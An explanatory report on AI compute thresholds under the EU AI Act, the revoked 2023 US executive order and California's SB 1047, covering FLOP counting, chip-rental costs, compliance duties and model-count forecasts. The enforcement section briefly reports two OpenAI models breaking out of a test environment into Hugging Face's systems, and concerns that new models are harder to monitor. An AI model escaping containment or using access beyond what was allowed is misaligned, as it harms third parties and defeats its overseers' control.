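# Compute thresholds and monitoring duties for frontier AI models, and their effect on developers' costs and margins

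## How training compute is counted and what a threshold triggers

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which the law places extra duties on an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer. Regulators count the arithmetic operations used to train the model. If the total exceeds the threshold, the developer may have to notify an authority, test the model for dangerous abilities, report accidents or monitor how customers use it. A US executive order set the first threshold in October 2023, but President Trump has since revoked the order. The European Union adopted a threshold in 2024, and several US states and members of Congress have written their own. The numbers differ, so "frontier model", the usual name for a model above the threshold, means something different under each law.

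The case for counting operations is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer can estimate the count before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets. The count also rises with spending, so small developers mostly stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler treat the threshold as a first filter, used to pick out models for closer review, not to decide what safeguards a model needs. How well the count reflects a model's danger is disputed.

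### A total and a speed

A language model is a large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes text in small pieces called tokens and predicts what comes next, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

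Training compute is counted in FLOP, the total number of operations, which is easily confused with FLOPS, chip makers' abbreviation for operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's rating in FLOPS the car's speed. The A100, a chip from the US company Nvidia, can do 312 trillion operations a second, and Heim and Koessler calculate that a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. One such chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, which is why developers train on thousands of chips at once. The 2023 US order set one threshold for the total compute used to train a model and another for the speed of a computing cluster, whatever its owner ran on it.

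### Two ways to count

In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gave developers two formulas to choose from. One starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of 6 in the compute formula. For each training token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

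Only active parameters enter the formula. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few parts of the network, so a model with a trillion parameters that uses 200 billion per token counts as 200 billion. The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text, but this makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

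The other formula starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier calculation to finish, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on the H100, the A100's successor. At 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, the training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the EU's threshold.

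Across 23 models with enough published detail, Erben and colleagues found that the chip formula and the design formula gave results that differed by an average factor of 1.4. They advised regulators to require both figures and use the geometric mean, partly because a large gap would suggest a counting error. The chip formula includes every operation the machines performed, but it cannot separate operations that count under a law from those that are excluded. The design formula can assign operations to a particular stage of training, but using it means revealing the model's architecture and the size of its dataset.

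The European Commission asks for less than its advisers wanted. Developers can estimate training compute by one method of their choice, as long as they document their assumptions and the error is no more than 30%. This margin doesn't matter for a model far above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it can determine whether a model near the threshold is counted as above it. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

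### From operations to dollars

The chip formula can also convert a threshold into chip-hours, which can then be priced. An H100 with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of 40% does 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, in an hour. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and 10^26 about 70 million. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and a cluster of that size would pass 10^25 in about 18 days and 10^26 in about six months.

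The price of a chip-hour varies by contract and month. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At the transaction price, 10^25 FLOP cost about $19 million and 10^26 about $190 million.

Other measures vary widely around that figure. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracked the price of one-year contracts, which rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), published by the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that the hourly rate on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists a much higher price, $5.97 per chip-hour, for prepaid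 blocks of H100s from Amazon's cloud business. The prices in the table come from these sources, and the totals are calculated from them at 40% utilisation.

| Price measure | Per H100-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $16 million | $163 million |
| Transaction index, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $19 million | $190 million |
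| Ornn rate, 7 September 2026 (정) | $3.28 | $23 million | $228 million |
| Median advertised rate, 12–18 October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $25 million | $245 million |
| Amazon prepaid blocks, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $41 million | $415 million |

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted mean of quotes from large clouds, smaller clouds and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices. Because the index price is a composite, few buyers pay exactly that rate. The market also changes, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus after a long shortage.

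Utilisation affects the cost as much as the hourly price does. At $2.74 an hour, 10^25 FLOP cost about $38 million at 20% utilisation and $13 million at 60%. Number format also matters, because chips do roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts both kinds of operation equally. A developer who trains in 8-bit could therefore reach the same threshold for about half the money.

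These sums cover only chip rental for the counted operations. They exclude failed runs, the experiments that precede a large run, salaries, and the cost of buying and cleaning data. Large developers own chips or rent them on long contracts at prices they do not publish. The table is best read as the market price of crossing the threshold in a single successful run.

### Which stages belong in the total

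The multiplication is easy, but deciding which operations to include has become harder. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training took 90% to 99% of the total compute, according to an essay by the research institute Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. Other stages have grown since. The last column below follows the European Commission's annex.

| Stage | What happens | In the EU total? |
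|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict text from a very large collection | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Training continues on chosen examples of good answers | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens what worked | Yes, except the training of separate models that score the attempts |
| Synthetic data | A model writes text for training | Yes if the text is private, no if it is public |
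| Distillation | A "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" | The student's training, but not the teacher's |
| Reuse | Training starts from, or merges, existing parameters | Yes, including the older model's compute |
| Exploratory experiments | Researchers learn what works | No |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Testers measure the model or try to make it misbehave | No |

Reinforcement learning is hard to count because generating practice can take far more compute than updating the model's parameters. The extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one practice move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They would include the practice because its value depends on the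 state of the model when it is generated. The European Commission has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but its general rule, to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, leads to the same result.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added about 1% and developers fine-tune the same model so often that constant re-measurement would be impractical. The concern about re-measurement still holds, but the 1% figure is out of date. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly a fifth of its compute budget for R1, a reasoning model, on stages after pre-training, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months.

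Under the European Commission's rule, the compute a developer must count for synthetic data depends on how it obtained the data. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100, while one who downloads similar text from a public source counts nothing for its creation. Erben and colleagues preferred to exclude reusable synthetic data, because an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote a text, or whether a model wrote it at all. They conceded that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data as something to count. The amounts can be large. For phi-4, a small model trained on an unusually high share of synthetic data, Epoch AI estimates that generating the data took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget.

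These choices can determine whether a law applies. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, a fifth as much on reinforcement learning and a quarter as much on generating private data, shares that resemble R1's and phi-4's. Pre-training alone falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the three stages together exceed it, at 1.16 × 10^25.

Distillation can make a model's training compute understate its capabilities. The student learns from the teacher's full table of probabilities for each next token, which carries more information than plain text, so it needs far less training. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A developer could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, never release it, and sell a student whose training counts as 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would add the operations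 the teacher performs while teaching, but not those used to train it, since nobody knows how to divide a teacher's training compute among its students.

Reusing an older model can instead lead to overcounting. If a developer takes a model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^24, the European Commission's rule gives the result a total of 1.1 × 10^25, so a modest update crosses the 10^25 threshold. Merging models can inflate the count further. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, joined into one mixture of experts, would count as 10^26 on a plain reading of that rule. Erben and colleagues suggested counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25, because they thought joining models mostly pools existing abilities. They acknowledged that a developer might exploit this approach to hide compute.

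### Four kinds of duty

Crossing a compute threshold costs a developer money only through the duties it triggers. Some duties add fixed costs, which stay the same however much the developer sells, such as the salary of the person who writes a safety report. Others add variable costs, which rise with use, such as the computing needed to check every conversation.

Paperwork and reporting are the cheapest duties. The developer notifies a regulator, publishes or files documents, and keeps records of how it arrived at its compute figure. Erben and colleagues say a regulator would want to see the chips used in each phase, their utilisation, the length of training, the model's architecture and the method of estimation. Any large developer already tracks most of this because compute is expensive, but bringing internal records up to a legal standard takes extra work by engineers and lawyers. The cost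 is almost entirely fixed. The EU's cybersecurity duty requires equipment as well as staff, and its cost also hardly changes with sales.

Evaluation before release means testing what a model can do or tends to do, often with outside experts. It takes staff, compute and time, and a delayed launch may cost more than the tests. The cost recurs with each new model, whatever the number of customers, so a company that releases six models a year pays more than one that releases a single model and sells it widely. At least in the EU, operations used for testing do not count toward the training total, so thorough testing cannot push a model over the threshold.

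Monitoring after release adds variable costs. Some of the monitoring is office work, such as reporting serious incidents, and some requires compute. For example, a developer may use a safeguard classifier, a second model that checks what users type or what the main model answers for misuse. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a 200-billion-parameter model uses 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A 10-billion-parameter classifier that reads every token adds 2 × 10^10 FLOP, or 5%. These model sizes are illustrative. For widely used systems, the compute spent on serving customers can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. If serving took a hundred times as much compute as training, this classifier would use as much compute as five training runs.

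A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to building more capable models, and a deployment lag makes the developer wait before using a new model in its own AI research. Under either limit, the chips can still earn money from customers, so the developer loses the difference between that income and what the forbidden research would have brought in, perhaps through a better model some months sooner. This loss is never invoiced and can't be calculated from the developer's accounts, but for a company in a close race it could exceed the other three costs combined.

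## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets two training-compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video normally counts as a "general-purpose AI model", one that can do a wide range of tasks. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model also poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that it could harm public health, safety or basic rights on a large scale, or cause harm that spreads across the EU market. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

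These duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Using a model only in-house can also count as putting it on the market, if the company needs it to deliver a product to others. The European Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has announced that it will enforce the Act according to its interpretation in the guidelines.

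### The presumption and how to contest it

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition matters more in practice because developers reserve chips long before they use them. The Commission expects a provider to estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run, and to notify it at that point if the estimate is above 10^25. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep tracking the model's compute for as long as the model exists. The notification is a short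 document that gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider calculated it.

The provider can argue in the same notification that its model poses no systemic risk. It must prove this with evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training hasn't finished. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission holds that they don't make the model itself less dangerous and belong in the later risk assessment. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end on the day it tells the provider, but they can return if the facts change.

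Since "the most advanced models" keep improving, a model just above 10^25 FLOP should have a better chance each year of escaping the presumption. The Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. Allowing developers to contest the presumption partly compensates for the threshold's age, but they have to make the case for each model separately.

The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists criteria that include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation, and must give new reasons. A provider that crossed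 the threshold without notifying the Commission can also be fined, and its duties date back to when the model qualified.

Below the threshold, a provider that releases an open-weight model under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation and need not appoint a representative. These exemptions no longer apply once the model has systemic risk.

### What the provider has to do

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four extra duties for these models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. The wording is broad, and the requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluation, for example, doesn't specify which tests to run. Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety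 and security, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Other companies may choose their own methods but must persuade the Commission that those methods are adequate.

| Duty in the Act | Main tasks in the Code |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Test for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattack skills, for harmful manipulation and for loss of human control; normally give outside evaluators access |
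| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Write a safety framework that fixes in advance which risks are acceptable; file a report on each model; keep collecting evidence after release |
| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Secure the model and its equipment | Protect the parameters against outside attackers and insiders |

Most of these costs are fixed, but the testing recurs with every new model, so a provider's costs depend partly on how the Commission counts models. The Commission counts generously, treating all the training that a provider does after one main pre-training run as part of the same model. A company that releases six versions from a single run therefore has to notify only one model, rather than the six it would have to notify after six separate pre-training runs above the threshold. It must still keep the risk assessment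 and documents up to date for each change.

### One model from planning to its first anniversary

Suppose a US company plans a model with 150 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The company, dates and model sizes are imaginary, but the deadlines come from the Act and the Code. Pre-training will take 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. The company also plans 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, over the threshold.

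Managers approve the plan on 1 February 2027. The company now knows that it will cross the threshold, and it has until 15 February to notify the European Commission through the EU SEND platform. It decides not to argue that the model will be well behind the best on the market, because it would have to hand over benchmark forecasts and probably details of the design, and its duties would still apply while it waited for an answer.

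The company has signed the Code, so it has four weeks from notification to adopt its safety framework. If it notified on the last day, the framework is due on 15 March. Training starts in April. During the run, staff conduct lighter tests at points the framework sets in advance, and the security team protects the partly trained model's parameters. Before release, the company runs the full evaluations, brings in outside testers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its framework. It also completes the paperwork every general-purpose model needs.

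The model goes on sale on 1 September 2027, and the AI Office receives its safety report. In October an intruder copies the parameters from a company server. The Code requires the company to submit a first report on a serious security breach like this within five days. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. In January 2028 the company adds another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. It has to reassess the risks and revise the documents, although the result isn't a new model. Because this is the company's most capable model, the Code also requires an updated safety report at least every six months, so one is due by March. The company also has to review its framework by the first anniversary, in September.

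A customer that modifies the model could end up with the same duties. The European Commission treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model as first released, that limit is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the customer doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A bank that licensed the parameters and used 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to retrain them would therefore become a provider only if it could neither find out nor estimate the original total. In that case it would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model and secure it, but its documents and data summary would need to cover only its own changes.

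Few customers will use 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $6 million at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per H100-hour. Ordinary fine-tuning takes much less compute. The Commission calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

### What compliance costs

The cost figures in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment do not cover the duties described above, because the original proposal for the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable. The Commission's FAQ describes the duties but does not estimate their cost.

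The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributes it to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks. Those problems concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, not the providers of large models.

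A fixed compliance cost would be proportionally largest for developers just above the EU threshold. At the chip-rental prices in the previous section, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $190 million. Every $1 million of compliance work would therefore add about 5% to the compute bill for the smaller run and 0.5% for the larger one. As shares of total development cost, these figures would be lower, because compute for the final run is only part of what a model costs to develop.

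### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It promised that during that first year it would treat companies that had signed the Code as acting in good faith, even if they hadn't yet carried out everything in it. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

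The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher limit applies, which is the 3% for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million, while one with €100 million risks up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, so the maximum weighs more heavily on smaller providers.

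According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about the four extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative and the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to be ready.

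In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who said at a press briefing on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents: how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

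It is less clear how much the AI Office can check for itself. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Relying on providers' declarations also weakens the threshold, because providers count the operations themselves.

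The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI keeps a database of notable AI models, with estimates of training compute for many of them. It held 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025, two of which were above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports these counts and uses the database to forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

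Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI worldwide. Past training runs suggested that it grows 6.3 times a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply and data-centre construction suggested 3.4 times. They weighted the slower estimate three times as heavily, which gives about 4.1 times a year, and they admit the weighting is subjective. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and serving customers.

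Dividing the training compute among models of different sizes was harder. In 2023 the models in the database used a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25, and models that used at least a tenth as much as it did accounted for about 90% of the total. The split had followed a similar pattern since 2017, so Kumar and Manning assumed that the pattern would continue. They let the largest model's share of each year's compute vary, mostly between 5% and 50%. A program then drew models at random in each size range until that range's compute ran out, and counted how many were above each threshold. The table gives the median of 1,000 runs and the range that contained 90% of them.

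| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The method gives 23 models for the end of 2024, against 24 in the database. A straight line between that figure and the median for the end of 2025 passes through about 30 in April 2025, which matches the count at the time. These were easy tests, because Kumar and Manning had set the size of the largest 2024 model by hand, using the real one, and already knew the April figure when they published. Every count from 2020 to 2023 also fell within the predicted range, but they had used those years to build the method. The forecast for 2026 to 2028 depends on whether the largest training runs keep growing with the total supply of compute. It will be too high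 if developers find ways to build better models with smaller runs.

None of these figures is a count of the models that the EU regulates. Some of the models are available only in other countries, such as China, and some that generate only images or video may not qualify as general-purpose. But the database also leaves out obscure models and is slow to add new ones, and the forecast ignores firms that become providers by modifying a model. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, which should provide an official count.

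In a March 2024 blog post, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had anticipated. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the Act regulates, but anyone can check his calculation. He estimated that 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. Adding 50% for bugs and failed hardware raised the estimate to $10.4 million, or $104 million for 10^26 FLOP. Many companies, probably including the French developer Mistral, had spent $10 million on a single training run, but very few had spent $100 million.

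The database had four models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and about 30 in April 2025, which supports the direction of Clark's prediction. It is harder to judge whether the prediction came true, because Clark didn't say how many the EU had anticipated, and a count of models doesn't show how many companies developed them.

### Proposals to change the threshold

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for instance because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. In October 2025 its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies on the rules for these models, including the work on compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). In February 2026 an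 internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, experts and national governments were pressing for an update, but the Commission still hadn't committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text on 27 July 2026, just before enforcement began.

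Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would be the simplest change. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. The relief would be temporary, since they expect 81 models to be above 10^26 two years later.

They also looked at a threshold that moves with the field, covering any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one so far. On the median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that. Developers would find it harder to plan, because their duties would depend on the size of a rival's training run, which may not be public. A moving threshold also makes sense only if a model's danger depends on how close it is to the frontier. If a given amount of compute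 is enough to make a model dangerous, the model remains dangerous after a competitor trains a bigger one.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, objects to both kinds of threshold because they count only training compute. A model can also gain ability when it runs, by reasoning for longer or producing many answers and choosing among them. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 if the developer uses enough inference compute. That model would be well below the EU threshold, and raising the threshold would leave it further below. Ansari would keep training compute as a first screen and add controls on how models run. Under the current Act, the Commission's remedy is to designate such a model, but it must first know that the model exists and what it can do.

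## The 2023 US executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and only required companies above it to file reports. California's legislature used the same threshold in a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Neither is in force, but the order led to a rare official estimate of how much work reporting takes, and SB 1047 shows what changes when a law counts the cost of training as well as the compute.

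### What the order required companies to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) targeted "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as large models that have a wide range of uses and could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The definition covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards against such misuse.

That definition is hard to apply before a model has been trained. The order instead used numerical thresholds until the Commerce Department set technical conditions. The main threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

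The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. At the October 2026 transaction price, that much compute costs about $190,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

The order required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if nobody had trained a large model on it. The rule covered any group of machines in one data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits a second, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, about six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

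Developers had to describe any training under way or planned, say who held the model's parameters, and explain how they protected the training and the parameters from theft and tampering. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, including any on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself. They reported to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order did not require models to meet any standard before release.

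### An official estimate of the paperwork

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. That September it proposed quarterly reports in a draft rule (Federal Register, 2024). By 15 April, for instance, a company would email the bureau a list of the training runs above 10^26 operations and the large clusters it planned for the six months before 15 October. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

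The bureau estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and noted that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend 333 hours a year, or about two weeks of one person's time every quarter. If five companies shared it, each would spend 1,000 hours a year.

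The draft rule gives no hourly wage, so converting hours to money requires assuming one. The rates below are illustrative and range from a modest figure for in-house staff to a typical rate for outside lawyers.

| Assumed cost per hour | All respondents, per year | Each of 15 companies | Share of a $190 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $500,000 | $33,000 | 0.02% |
| $200 | $1 million | $67,000 | 0.04% |
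| $500 | $2.5 million | $167,000 | 0.09% |

The last column shows one company's yearly cost as a percentage of the cost of renting chips for 10^26 operations. Even if the bureau had underestimated the hours tenfold, the highest figure would stay below 1%.

The estimate leaves out several costs, though. It covers the time spent on the survey but not the security measures or tests that the answers describe, which cost far more than describing them. It also excludes the hours for a separate survey on biological models. The bureau expected the number of respondents to grow. It called the information "extremely sensitive" but did not estimate what a leak might cost.

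CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, objected mainly to the quarterly reporting schedule. It wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions, and it warned that quarterly filings would also burden the officials reading them. Moving from four reports a year to one would probably save less than three-quarters of the hours, since each report would have more to cover.

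Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Trump, 2025), he also told White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind or replace it where appropriate. The text doesn't mention the draft reporting rule, which was meant to carry out the 2023 order. The Defense Production Act remains, so a later president could ask for the same reports without a new law from Congress.

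### Why SB 1047 counted dollars as well

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its compute threshold was initially 10^26 operations, the same as the executive order's. The early version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* also covered models trained with less compute if a developer could reasonably expect them to perform as well as one trained with that much. Startups and open-source developers feared that the bill would reach them, so Wiener replaced the performance clause with a cost test. To be covered, a model then had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. "We're not looking to cover startups," Wiener told a town hall, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

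The cost test also protected small companies from future changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, explains that a state agency could change the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold. A company that spent less than $100 million on a training run would therefore stay outside the law even if computing became cheaper.

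The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version both houses passed, would have required developers to value compute at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, regardless of what they had paid. The bill's cost test excluded salaries and data, and it treated chips that a company owned as if the company had rented them.

In 2024 the bill's compute and cost tests nearly coincided. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* quotes Jack Clark's estimate that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million to $100 million. The paper describes the tests as alternatives, but a model had to meet both. At 2026 prices, the result depends on the numerical precision a developer uses in training. At the October transaction price, the 16-bit run costs $190 million, well above the cost limit, but an 8-bit run costs about $95 million, just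 below it. At the median advertised price for the same month, the 8-bit run would cost about $123 million and the bill would apply. The bill did not specify which average price to use, and it left the calculation to the developer, subject to a reasonableness standard.

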